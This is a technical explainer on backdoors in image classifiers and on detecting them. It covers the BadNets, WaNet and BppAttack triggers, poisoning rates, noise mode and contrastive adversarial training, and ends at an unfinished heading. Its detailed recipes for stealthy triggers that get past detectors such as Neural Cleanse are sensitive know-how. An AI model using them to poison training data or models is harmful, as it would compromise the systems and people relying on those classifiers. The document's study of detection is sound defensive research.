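# Detecting stealthy backdoor triggers in vision models: image warping (WaNet), bit-depth reduction (BppAttack) and the limits of detection

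## What a backdoor in an image classifier is, and what a detector must decide

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, a kind of traffic sign or an animal. Almost all classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers (the weights) that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody trains into such a network and that appears only when the picture contains a particular change, called the trigger. On every other picture the network works as its owner expects. Some authors call a backdoor a Trojan.

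A trigger can be as obvious as a sticker on a road sign or so slight that people overlook it. Two attacks with slight triggers have become standard tests for detectors. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) faintly warps the whole image, and *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) slightly reduces its colour depth. Both teams reported that their backdoors evaded the detectors they tried. Later methods do catch them, but each only under certain conditions, which depend on who trained the model and what the defender has access to.

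### The simplest case: a bright pixel in the corner

Most of the vocabulary comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a network that reads 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in every genuine image, so no genuine image sets off the backdoor. Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger and a false label to each copy, and retrained the network on the originals and copies together. The network learned to read ordinary digits correctly but to give a false label when the trigger was present.

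The target class is the label that the attacker wants. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes images that truly belong to the target class, because with ten equally common classes, a model without a backdoor would otherwise have an ASR of about 10% from classifying those images correctly. Clean accuracy, also called benign accuracy, is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly.

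The poisoning rate is the share of the training images that carry the trigger:

poisoning rate = poisoned images / (poisoned images + clean images)

Gu and colleagues found that poisoning 10% of the training images was enough to plant a backdoor. Guo and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition that used black-framed glasses as the trigger and succeeded more than 90% of the time with only about 0.01% of the training images poisoned.

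Gu and colleagues trained a separate backdoored network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, so a buyer who tests such a network on held-out clean images will find nothing wrong with it. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger. The attack also worked on traffic signs. When stop signs were marked with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, a backdoored detector misclassified 90% of them as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake with 95% confidence on a photograph of a real stop sign marked this way.

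Someone has to plant a backdoor in a network, whereas an adversarial example is a small change to an image that fools an honestly trained network by exploiting a weakness it already has.

Later papers mostly replace the digit-to-digit scheme with one of two others. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered image goes to the same target class, whatever it shows. In an all-to-all attack, the label moves up by one, so a triggered 3 becomes a 4. An all-to-all backdoor has to recognise the true class before shifting it, so its success rate tends to stay close to clean accuracy. In the digit experiments, the error was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean ones. The choice of scheme affects detection because many detectors look for one class that images are suspiciously easy to push into, and an all-to-all backdoor need not produce one. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*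 (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates five model detectors and lists four of them as not covering all-to-all attacks.

### Who trains the model

Some attackers only supply data. They put altered pictures on the internet and wait for a developer to collect and train on them. Guo and colleagues call this partial control. The developer may look through the training set, where a picture of a ship labelled "frog" stands out no matter how faint the trigger is. Some attackers therefore use a clean-label attack, in which they alter only pictures that already belong to the target class and leave the labels correct.

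Under full control, the attacker trains the model. The victim has outsourced the training or downloaded a finished network, and receives only the result. Nguyen and Tran assume this for WaNet, with customers who deploy the model as delivered. Wang and colleagues assume it for BppAttack and also give the attacker control of the model's implementation. Other authors use different names for the same distinction. Xu and colleagues separate "poison training" from "supply-chain" attacks, and *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists both WaNet and BppAttack as "training controllable".

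Full control of training is a strong assumption. The attacker can use false labels without being noticed when no outsider sees the training set. The attacker can also add extra kinds of training example, or change the quantity that training minimises, so that the network responds to one exact trigger and ignores similar changes. Both WaNet and BppAttack rely on that freedom. However, the attacker does not control how the model is used afterwards. As Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Learning*, the user can still process each picture before the network sees it, and a user who has the model file, not just access over the internet, can also examine or alter the network.

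### Four tasks under one name

Papers on "backdoor defence" address at least four different problems, and a good result on one of them may say nothing about another.

| Task | What comes out | What the defender holds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding poisoned training images | A verdict on each training image | The training set, often with a model trained on it |
| Flagging a triggered image at run time | A verdict on each incoming image | The model or only its outputs, usually with a few clean images |
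| Judging a whole model | A verdict on the model | The weights, usually with a few clean images |
| Removing a backdoor | A repaired model | The weights, usually with a few clean images |

Nguyen and Tran set aside defences that search the training set, because a customer who receives a finished model does not have that set. Experimenters can still run these defences on WaNet, because BackdoorBench publishes the poisoned training images alongside its backdoored models. A high score in such a test is of little use to the customer WaNet's attacker targets.

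"A few clean images" usually means hundreds or thousands. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, most defences received 1% of the training data and some received 5%, which is 500 and 2,500 images for a training set of 50,000. It is reasonable to assume that a customer has this many if they need test images anyway to check accuracy, but less safe to assume it of someone who screens models from a public repository. Methods that use only the model's weights need no images, and this report calls them weight-level detection when they produce a verdict on the model.

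A great advantage of run-time detection over judging a model in advance is that the trigger is in the picture when an attacker uses the backdoor. But the detector must decide about every picture, quickly, for as long as the system runs. Guo and colleagues give autonomous driving as a case where a slow answer is useless. A defender who judges the whole model in advance has more time, but has never seen the trigger and does not know the target class.

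Removing a backdoor is a separate task from detecting one, though the two are easily confused. The usual removal methods are pruning, which disables parts of the network, and fine-tuning, which trains it a little further on clean images. A defender can apply either to every model as a precaution without learning whether it had a backdoor. A fall in ASR after pruning is evidence that the pruned parts carried the backdoor, but deciding whether a model is backdoored requires a measurement that differs between backdoored and clean networks, and a threshold. A low ASR also doesn't mean that the repaired model classifies triggered images correctly, since a triggered stop sign that is no longer classified as a speed limit may still be classified as something else. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns their true label.

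The literature does not always keep these tasks separate. Xu and colleagues, for example, compare 17 defences, of which nine remove backdoors, five assess models and three are classed as "input detection". One of those three, CT, searches the training set for poisoned images and must be part of the training process. The other two examine images at run time.

### How to score a detector

For a detector of triggered images, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered images that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. With TP and FN for the triggered images it catches and misses, and FP and TN for the clean images it wrongly flags and rightly passes:

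TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

Neither TPR nor FPR means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100%. It also matters how rare triggered pictures are. If ten pictures in 10,000 carry a trigger, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% will catch nine or ten of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more triggers but also flags more clean images. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under it, AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen triggered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but it can overstate how well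 they would work in practice. A defender must pick a threshold without having seen the trigger, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many triggers at the low false-positive rate needed in practical use.

The same measures apply to detectors that judge models instead of images. Each model in the test set requires a full training run, so test sets are small. With 20 backdoored models, missing one lowers the TPR by five percentage points.

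### The parts of a network where a backdoor leaves traces

Most experiments on WaNet and BppAttack use convolutional networks, often ResNet-18, a design with 18 layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over its input. Each filter produces one output map, called a channel, whose values are high wherever the input resembles the filter's pattern. In the digit network of Gu and colleagues, the first layer has 16 filters of 5 by 5 pixels and so produces 16 channels. Some of those filters responded specifically to the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, they found no such filters in the first layer, but three groups of units in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. The values a network's layers compute are called its activations, and the space they span is its feature space.

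Batch normalisation usually follows a convolution. For each channel it subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

output = γ · (input − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training μ and σ come from the current batch of images; in the finished model they are fixed averages. The whole step then amounts to multiplying each channel by a constant and adding another. Anyone who wants to know from the weights how strongly a channel can react has to include that constant, because a filter with modest weights can still produce large swings if γ is large or σ is small.

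Vision transformers process images differently, as *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin et al., 2026) describes. The network cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector called a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens. The network adds one more, the [CLS] token, which collects information about the whole image rather than representing a patch. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. At the end, the classification head computes one score per class from the [CLS] token's final vector.

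### BackdoorBench and the image collections

BackdoorBench provides shared code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, a public table of results, and downloadable backdoored models, so researchers can compare methods under the same settings.

Papers on backdoors tend to use the same few image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, 50,000 of them for training. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, in 100 classes. GTSRB is a German collection of about 52,000 traffic-sign images in 43 classes. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images from 200 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. ImageNet200, as Xu and colleagues use the name, also has 200 ImageNet classes, with 1,300 images in each.

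Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10 alone, where experiments take little compute but results may not carry over to other datasets. Wu and colleagues scored defences by how far they lowered the attack success rate (ASR) and how little clean accuracy they lost. Most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images.

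## The warping trigger used by WaNet

WaNet's trigger moves the picture's contents by a fraction of a pixel without adding anything to them. The direction and amount vary slightly from region to region, as if the photograph were printed on rubber and pulled gently at several points. Nguyen and Tran chose this kind of change because people easily spot something that does not belong in a scene but are bad at noticing small geometric distortions, which neural networks recognise very well.

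WaNet uses an elastic warp instead of a simpler geometric change such as rotating or tilting the picture. Moving a camera also rotates or tilts the picture, so a rotated image could be identical to an ordinary photograph of the same scene, and that photograph would set off the backdoor by accident. An elastic warp bends the picture smoothly by different amounts in different places, which moving a camera does not do, and the result still looks natural.

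### Building the warping field

Before training, the attacker draws one warping field at random and then uses it for every triggered image, both in training and in the later attack. The field holds two numbers for each pixel of the output image, a horizontal and a vertical offset, which give the place in the original image where the pixel's value comes from. With M for the field, the recipe is

M = φ( ↑( ψ( rand(k, k, 2) ) · s ) )

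which is easiest to read from the inside outwards:

1. Lay k by k control points evenly over the image and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each. The default is k = 4, which gives 16 points and 32 numbers.
2. Divide all the numbers by the mean of their absolute values (ψ). Their average size is now exactly 1, whatever the draw happened to be.
3. Multiply by the strength s, which is 0.5 by default.
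4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image (↑) by bicubic interpolation, which runs smooth curves through neighbouring control points and reads off an offset for every pixel in between. In an image 32 pixels wide the control points are about ten pixels apart, so adjacent pixels move almost together.
5. Clip any offset that points outside the image (φ), since it would otherwise leave a suspicious black border.

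Nguyen and Tran borrowed control points from thin-plate splines, a standard technique for bending images. Because their points lie on a regular grid, they could replace the spline calculation with ordinary bicubic enlargement.

To apply the field, the program takes each output pixel's value from the point in the original image that its offset indicates. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program uses bilinear interpolation, which averages the four surrounding pixels and gives more weight to the nearer ones. The secret part of a default WaNet trigger is only the 32 random numbers, whatever the image size.

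### How far the pixels move

Nguyen and Tran describe M as a shift relative to each pixel's own position, so a reader might take s for a number of pixels. The WaNet training script that accompanies *FeatureRE* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022), a later detection method, works in other units. Positions along each side of the image run from −1 to 1, and the script adds s times the normalised offset, divided by the image height H. On that scale neighbouring pixels are 2 / (H − 1) apart. The average offset along each axis, at the control points, is therefore

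(s / H) · (H − 1) / 2 ≈ s / 2 pixels

For s = 0.5 and H = 32, this comes to 0.24 pixels. The largest possible draw is about twice the average, so the biggest shifts are close to half a pixel. For example, if a control point has normalised offsets of 0.6 and −1.6, the output pixel there takes its value from a point 0.15 pixels to the right and 0.39 pixels up.

The image height almost cancels out of the formula, so the default setting moves the contents by about a quarter of a pixel whether the image is 32 or 224 pixels wide. Relative to image width, the warp is about seven times weaker in the larger image.

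Nguyen and Tran judged the warp to be almost invisible when k is below 6 and s is below 0.75. They explained how the attack works to 40 people, who still misjudged 28% of the images in a test with traffic signs.

### What the warp does to pixel values

The effect on pixel values follows from the interpolation rule; the derivation here is not from Nguyen and Tran's paper. Take a single row of pixels, and let d be the offset to the right at pixel i, somewhere between 0 and 1. Then

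new value = (1 − d) · x(i) + d · x(i + 1) = x(i) + d · (x(i + 1) − x(i))

The change is the offset times the difference between the pixel and its neighbour. In two dimensions the same reasoning gives

change ≈ d_h · g_h + d_v · g_v

where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical offsets and g_h and g_v are the steps in brightness to the next pixel in each direction, together called the local gradient. The approximation leaves out a term multiplied by d_h · d_v, which is only about 0.06 when both offsets are 0.24.

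In a flat area such as a clear sky, the gradient is zero, so the warp changes nothing however large the offset. At an edge, it can change pixel values a great deal. If a pixel has a value of 40 and its right-hand neighbour has a value of 200, a shift of half a pixel towards the neighbour changes the 40 to 120. A shift of a quarter of a pixel, which is near the default average, changes it to 80, twice the original value.

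WaNet applies the same warping field to every image, but the resulting pixel changes differ from image to image. Subtracting the original from a WaNet image leaves faint outlines of that particular picture's edges, rather than the same bright square that BadNets leaves each time. The sign of the change also varies, because an offset that brightens a pixel on the dark side of an edge would darken it if the light and dark sides were swapped. WaNet therefore has no constant added pixel pattern for a detector to find.

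Interpolation also blurs the image very slightly, and this effect depends little on which field the attacker drew. It happens because interpolation averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail. If a row alternates between 0 and 255, a half-pixel shift turns every output value into 127.5, and the stripes become flat grey. More generally, a shift of d pixels (up to one half) leaves 1 − 2d of the contrast in such a pattern, so a quarter-pixel shift leaves half. Broad shapes keep nearly all of their contrast. The blur is strongest where the offset is near half a pixel and absent where the offset is zero.

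During training, a network can therefore learn to distinguish triggered images from clean ones by either the geometry of the secret warping field or the detail lost in warping. Mislabeling the triggered images does not by itself make the network use the geometry.

### Noise mode

With ordinary training on clean and triggered images, Nguyen and Tran got networks with high clean accuracy and a high ASR that had nevertheless learned pixel-level traces instead of the warp. Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for small trigger patterns, caught these networks. Their remedy, which they call noise mode, is to include images that carry a disturbed version of the warp and keep their correct labels. For each training image the attacker picks one of three treatments at random:

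| Treatment | Label | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|
| None | True class | 0.7 |
| Warp with M | Target class | 0.1 |
| Warp with M plus random noise | True class | 0.2 |

The images with the noisy warp are also interpolated, and their offsets are on average at least as large as those of M, so missing detail no longer indicates the false label. To fit the labels of both kinds of image, the network has to respond to the smooth warp but not to the noisy one.

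Nguyen and Tran describe this noise in two incompatible ways. Their formula adds a random number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 to each offset, but their text calls the noise Gaussian, which would make it unbounded and require them to specify a standard deviation. The script in *FeatureRE* follows the formula. Its noise moves each point by up to about half a pixel along each axis and by a quarter of a pixel on average, which is as much as the trigger itself does at its control points. However, the script draws the noise separately for every pixel, so the noise jitters the image, whereas the trigger bends it smoothly.

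In slides for the conference talk, Nguyen and Tran write that noise mode is meant to "guarantee the uniqueness of warping field". The training examples do not fully ensure this. Every noise image contains the secret field with jitter added, so the network never sees an image warped by a different smooth field and given its true label. The script also uses jittered copies of M to measure accuracy on noise images. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that jitter switches the backdoor off, but little evidence about whether a second smooth field, generated the same way from different random numbers, would also switch it on. A defender who tests random smooth warps would want to know that.

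Noise mode is also one reason why the attack suits someone who controls training. An attacker who only supplies data could put both kinds of warped image into the training set, but 30% of the set would then be altered. The script instead alters images during training. In each batch, it gives a tenth of the images the trigger and a false label and, at Nguyen and Tran's settings, applies the noisy warp to another fifth. After the warp, it applies random changes such as cropping and rotation, which developers commonly use to make a network less sensitive to framing. The network therefore learns to recognise the trigger even when the warped image has been slightly shifted or rotated.

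### Attack results

Nguyen and Tran tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity face photographs. CelebA has no suitable ready-made classes, so they made eight by combining three yes-or-no attributes (heavy make-up, slightly open mouth, smiling). They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and versions of ResNet-18 for the other datasets. All figures are percentages, and noise accuracy is the share of images with the noisy warp that the network labels correctly.

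| Dataset | Clean accuracy, all-to-one | ASR, all-to-one | Noise accuracy, all-to-one | Clean accuracy, all-to-all | ASR, all-to-all | Noise accuracy, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 | 99.44 | 95.90 | 94.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 | 94.43 | 93.36 | 91.47 |
| GTSRB | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 | 99.39 | 98.31 | 98.96 |
| CelebA | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 | 78.73 | 78.58 | 76.12 |

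When the attack aims to send every triggered image to one class, its success rate (ASR) is at least 98.78%. On CelebA, the ASR is 99.33%, while the classifier's accuracy on clean images is 78.99% according to the paper's table and 79.77% according to its text. When noise is added to the warp, the classifier's accuracy is nearly as high as on clean images, with the largest gap, a little over two percentage points, on CelebA.

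The all-to-all ASRs are lower but mostly follow clean accuracy, as is usual for this scheme. The network classifies only 78.73% of clean CelebA images correctly, so an ASR of 78.58% is about as high as one could expect. The exception is MNIST, where the ASR is 3.5 points below clean accuracy, which means that the backdoor fails on some digits that the network otherwise classifies correctly.

Counting triggered images that already belong to the target class makes little difference when the ASR is this high. The evaluation code in *FeatureRE* includes these images, but the stricter definition of ASR excludes them. If Nguyen and Tran also included them, excluding the 1,000 target-class images among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would lower the 99.55% ASR by at most 0.05 percentage points.

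The result also does not depend on the particular random field. Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 models with eight different random fields and got an average ASR of 99.40%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Clean accuracy varied even less. When they made k or s small, the ASR fell, while clean accuracy and noise accuracy did not change. They argue that a very faint warp leaves triggered images almost identical to clean ones, and since only a tenth of the training images carry the false label, the network fails to learn those labels, as it would with occasional labeling mistakes. The attacker therefore needs a warp strong enough for the network to learn but weak enough to go unnoticed, and the default settings meet both conditions for small images.

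Finally, Nguyen and Tran tested whether the trigger still works when images are photographed from a screen. They displayed 50 clean and 50 triggered images, photographed them with a phone and ran the photographs through the network. It classified 98% of the clean images correctly and assigned 96% of the triggered ones to the target class. The second figure represents 48 of 50 images and has a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 99%.

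Photographing a screen resamples every image, clean or triggered, and covers up the fine traces of the earlier interpolation. If the backdoor depended on those traces alone, many clean photographs would probably set it off, or many triggered ones would fail to. Neither happened in this small test, which fits the claim that the network responds to the geometry of the warp.

WaNet's test with images shown on a screen is a weaker demonstration of a physical attack than the BadNets stop-sign experiment, because the warp was already in the digital file. The BadNets attacker could stick a yellow square on a stop sign, but a WaNet attacker would have to warp everything the camera sees or alter the image between the camera and the network. The attack is therefore best suited to systems where the attacker submits image files.

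### Later copies of the attack

Most later tests of detectors use WaNet models that other groups trained, and the result with Neural Cleanse suggests that a copy trained without noise mode would be easier to detect. BackdoorBench's copies use noise mode. *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists a WaNet setting called cross_ratio with the value 2, and describes the attacker as controlling training so that only the fixed warp activates the backdoor. The documentation of the benchmark's WaNet code, *attack.Wanet*, describes cross_ratio as the ratio of "cross" samples (noise images) in a batch, but a share of the batch cannot be 2. In FeatureRE's script, the number of noise images is the number of triggered images times cross_ratio. If BackdoorBench uses the setting the same way, it has two noise images for every triggered one, the same proportion as Nguyen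 and Tran's 0.2 to 0.1. At a poisoning rate of 1%, noise images would then make up 2% of the training data.

Reimplementations of WaNet for larger images can differ a good deal from the original. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), which is about training a clean model on poisoned data, includes a WaNet attack on ImageNet with k = 224, s = 1 and no noise mode, because noise mode made the attack much less effective there. The arithmetic above suggests why the default settings were changed. A quarter of a pixel is a small shift in a large photograph, where neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar values, so the default warp changes little. But if the images are 224 pixels wide, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, k = 224 puts a control point on every pixel. Each pixel then has its own random offset, and the field is no longer smooth. The trigger becomes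 a fixed jitter of the same kind as the noise that noise mode adds, which would make the two much harder for a network to distinguish. A detector's score against this version can't be used as its score against the smooth warp with noise mode.

A reimplementation of WaNet can also fail as an attack. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) adapted WaNet and two other attacks to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by training only a small added network and keeping the image encoder fixed. They also ran BadCLIP, an attack designed for that setting. They used default settings and poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning images. On ImageNet classes seen in training, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 79% over the four attacks, with a standard deviation of 39 points, so at least one attack must have worked badly. The average does not show whether that was WaNet. A detection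 rate for WaNet is therefore best read alongside the ASR of the same models, because missing a backdoor that hardly works matters little.

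## Triggers made by changing the bits of pixel values

WaNet moves the contents of a picture. Other attacks leave the contents in place and change the pixel values by a few units, too little for most people to notice. Two of these attacks are easy to confuse because both change the bits of those values. BppAttack rounds every value to a coarser scale, while least-significant-bit embedding writes a chosen message into the last bit of the values.

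BPP stands for bits per pixel, and in papers on detecting backdoors it usually means BppAttack, as it does for Wu and colleagues. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (2023) also describes a "BPP attack", but on networks that compress images instead of classifying them. In that attack, bits per pixel measures the size of the compressed file, and the trigger makes the network produce a larger file than necessary. A bit-plane trigger in the strict sense is a pattern written into chosen bits, and of these attacks only least-significant-bit embedding uses one. Detection results for BPP or Bpp on image classifiers concern BppAttack and do not apply to embedded messages.

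### Three ways to alter the value 142

An ordinary colour image stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Each number takes eight bits, worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. For example, 142 is 10001110 in binary, or 128 + 8 + 4 + 2. The same bit taken from every value in the image forms a black-and-white picture called a bit-plane. In a photograph, the highest bit-plane shows the rough shapes of the scene, and the lowest usually looks like noise.

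Rounding 142 to the nearest of 32 evenly spaced levels, as BppAttack does by default, gives about 140. Clearing the three lowest bits also leaves 32 possible values, but it turns 142 into 136. Setting only the lowest bit to 1, as an embedded message might, gives 143. Nearby values show how the three operations differ:

| Original value | Rounded to 32 levels | Three lowest bits cleared | Lowest bit set to 1 |
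|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 140 | 136 | 141 |
| 142 | 140 | 136 | 143 |
| 143 | 140 | 136 | 143 |
| 144 | 148 | 144 | 145 |

Rounding can raise or lower a value by up to about four units. Clearing bits can only lower it, by up to seven units, which darkens the picture slightly. Rewriting the lowest bit changes a value by one unit or not at all.

### BppAttack's rounding rule

Wang and colleagues chose colour depth because research on vision had found that people are insensitive to small changes in it. Their rule reduces a value x from m bits to d bits:

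T(x) = round( x / (2^m − 1) · (2^d − 1) ) / (2^d − 1) · (2^m − 1)

With m = 8 and the default d = 5, the rule first puts x on a scale from 0 to 31, rounds it to a whole number there, and then stretches the result back to the range from 0 to 255. For the value 142:

142 / 255 · 31 = 17.26, which rounds to 17

17 / 31 · 255 = 139.8, or about 140

At most 32 values can remain in each channel (red, green or blue) of the image. The run command that Wang and colleagues published with their code also sets the number of levels to 32.

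Because the 32 levels run from 0 to 255, they are about 8.23 units apart instead of exactly 8, so the three lowest bits of a rounded value are not always zero. For example, 140 is 10001100 in binary. These bits add no information, though, because the five upper bits are enough to identify the level. Looking for an empty bit-plane would therefore miss the trigger, but counting the distinct values in each channel could expose it.

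The rule is the same for every image, but the change it makes depends on the image's pixel values. A pixel of 140 keeps its value, one of 143 loses about three units and one of 144 gains about four. Pure black and pure white are among the 32 levels, so they never change. On handwritten digits, which are mostly black, the trigger therefore changes only the grey edges of the strokes. As with WaNet, subtracting the original images from the triggered ones leaves no constant pattern.

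BppAttack's transformation depends only on the bit depth and whether dithering is used. It has no random component like WaNet's secret warping field, so anyone who knows the method can produce the trigger. A defender could apply each bit depth to some clean images and check whether the predictions move to one class. An ordinary image that another program has already reduced to the same levels might also activate the backdoor by accident.

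### Dithering

Rounding can make small differences larger. The values 143 and 144 are one unit apart before rounding and eight apart afterwards. Where brightness changes gradually, as in a clear sky or on a smooth painted surface, this produces visible steps called colour banding. Wang and colleagues hide the bands with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a standard method from 1976 that mixes pixels of two neighbouring levels so that their average is close to the original shade.

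The method goes through the image row by row from the top, and from left to right within each row. At each pixel it does the following:

1. Round the current value, including any corrections it has received from earlier pixels, to the nearest level.
2. Subtract the rounded value from the value before rounding. The difference is the error.
3. Add 7/16 of the error to the pixel on the right, 3/16 to the one below and to the left, 5/16 to the one directly below, and 1/16 to the one below and to the right.

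If the first pixel is 142, it becomes 139.84 and leaves an error of 2.16. The pixel on its right receives 0.95 of that error, and the three below receive 0.41, 0.68 and 0.14. As errors accumulate, a later pixel exceeds 143.95, the midpoint between two levels, and rounds up to 148. Across a large area of uniform 142, about a quarter of the pixels end up at 148 and the rest at 140, so the average stays at 142. Single pixels can change by more than the four units that plain rounding allows, up to nearly one full step of 8.23, but the eye blends them at a normal viewing distance. The picture still contains the same 32 levels per channel.

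Wang and colleagues' published pseudocode would not do this. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen define the error as input minus output, as in the steps above, but the pseudocode subtracts input from output, which would push the neighbours further in the direction of the rounding instead of compensating for it. It also works from right to left but passes part of the error to the right, to pixels it has already processed. Its worst mistake is to overwrite each neighbour with the current pixel's value plus a share of the error, instead of adding that share to the neighbour's own value. A program that followed these lines exactly would turn a photograph into vertical stripes in the colours of its top row.

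The triggered images shown in the paper look like normal photographs, so the experiments must have used a different routine from the printed one, probably one closer to the standard method. Anyone reproducing the attack should check the dithering in the released program before relying on the printed version. Copies of the attack may also differ in whether they use dithering, because BackdoorBench's *attack.Bpp* lets the user switch it off. A detector that picks up the fine speckle of dithering may do worse on models whose trigger is plain rounding.

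### Why so small a trigger is hard to learn

To learn the backdoor, a network has to give different labels to two copies of a picture whose pixel values differ by only a few units out of 255. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, penalises the network for assigning low probability to the label it was given. Wang and colleagues found that training with cross-entropy alone had difficulty converging on such small changes. One likely reason is that the rounding has no fixed shape for a filter to match. The network must detect that the values fall on a coarse scale, while everything else in the picture is still typical of the true class.

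A second difficulty is getting the network to respond only to the rounding, because it can also fit the false labels by responding to many other kinds of faint disturbance. Neural Cleanse flagged a model that Wang and colleagues had trained in the ordinary way.

BppAttack addresses both problems with contrastive adversarial training. Contrastive learning trains the network to produce similar activations for images with the same label and different activations for images with different labels. A clean picture of a ship and its copy with rounded pixel values have different labels in the poisoned data, so training pushes their activations apart even though the pictures are nearly identical.

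The adversarial part of the training makes the network respond more narrowly to the trigger. Wang and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which changes an image in many small steps, each chosen to make the network favour a particular class, while keeping the total change within a limit. This gives them faint changes that make the network classify clean images as the target class without the trigger. The changed images serve as negative examples, from which the network learns not to treat such changes as a sign of the target class. The noisy warps in WaNet have the same purpose. BackdoorBench lets the user set the share of negative examples, so models labelled Bpp can differ in how narrowly they respond to the trigger.

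BppAttack needs no second network, and training took about 19% longer than normal. On 200 ImageNet classes, this added 78 minutes, compared with 450 for ISSBA, an earlier attack that first trains a separate network to hide a different trigger in each image. The success rate on those classes was 99.78% for BppAttack and 99.54% for ISSBA.

### BppAttack's results

Wang and colleagues used the four datasets on which Nguyen and Tran had tested WaNet, and similar networks. All figures are percentages.

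| Dataset | Clean accuracy, all-to-one | ASR, all-to-one | Clean accuracy, all-to-all | ASR, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.36 | 99.79 | 99.25 | 98.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.54 | 99.91 | 94.73 | 94.32 |
| GTSRB | 99.25 | 99.96 | 99.46 | 99.29 |
| CelebA | 79.06 | 99.99 | 78.84 | 78.72 |

The backdoor lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points compared with networks trained without it. The all-to-one ASR was between 99.79% and 99.99%, and the all-to-all ASR was within one percentage point of clean accuracy, as is usual for that scheme. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was at least 99.97% with four other network designs.

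BppAttack claims higher clean accuracy and a higher ASR than WaNet in the all-to-one setting. Its results show this on three datasets, but on MNIST, WaNet is slightly higher on both. The WaNet figures match those of Nguyen and Tran to the second decimal, so Wang and colleagues probably took them from the earlier paper. Comparing the two triggers under BppAttack's training method is more informative, because the difference can't come from the training method. Trained this way, WaNet's warp reached an ASR of 99.35% on CIFAR-10 and 98.52% on GTSRB, slightly below the 99.91% and 99.96% for reduced colour depth.

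Wang and colleagues also varied the number of bits on CIFAR-10. The table shows how each setting changes a pixel value without dithering, calculated from the rounding rule.

| Bits kept (d) | Levels per channel | Distance between levels | Largest change to a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 36.4 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 64 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

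The ASR stayed high up to six bits and fell at seven, where no value changes by more than about one unit. Wu and colleagues also found that fewer bits gave a higher ASR in their own test of three to seven bits. The trigger could therefore be about half as strong as it is at the default of five bits and still work.

The attack also needs enough triggered examples. Wang and colleagues alternate between clean and triggered images during training and call the fraction of triggered steps the injection rate. At low rates, the network failed to learn the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed between rates of 2.5% and 30%, so an attacker can raise the rate within that range without it showing in ordinary tests.

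A buyer may train the delivered network further. To test whether the backdoor would survive, Wang and colleagues combined BppAttack with an existing technique for making backdoors persist through such training, then fine-tuned the network on 5,000 JPEG-compressed images. The ASR was 86.52% afterwards. This figure measures whether the backdoor survives in the weights, not whether the trigger survives when someone saves a triggered image as a JPEG.

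### Writing a message into the lowest bits

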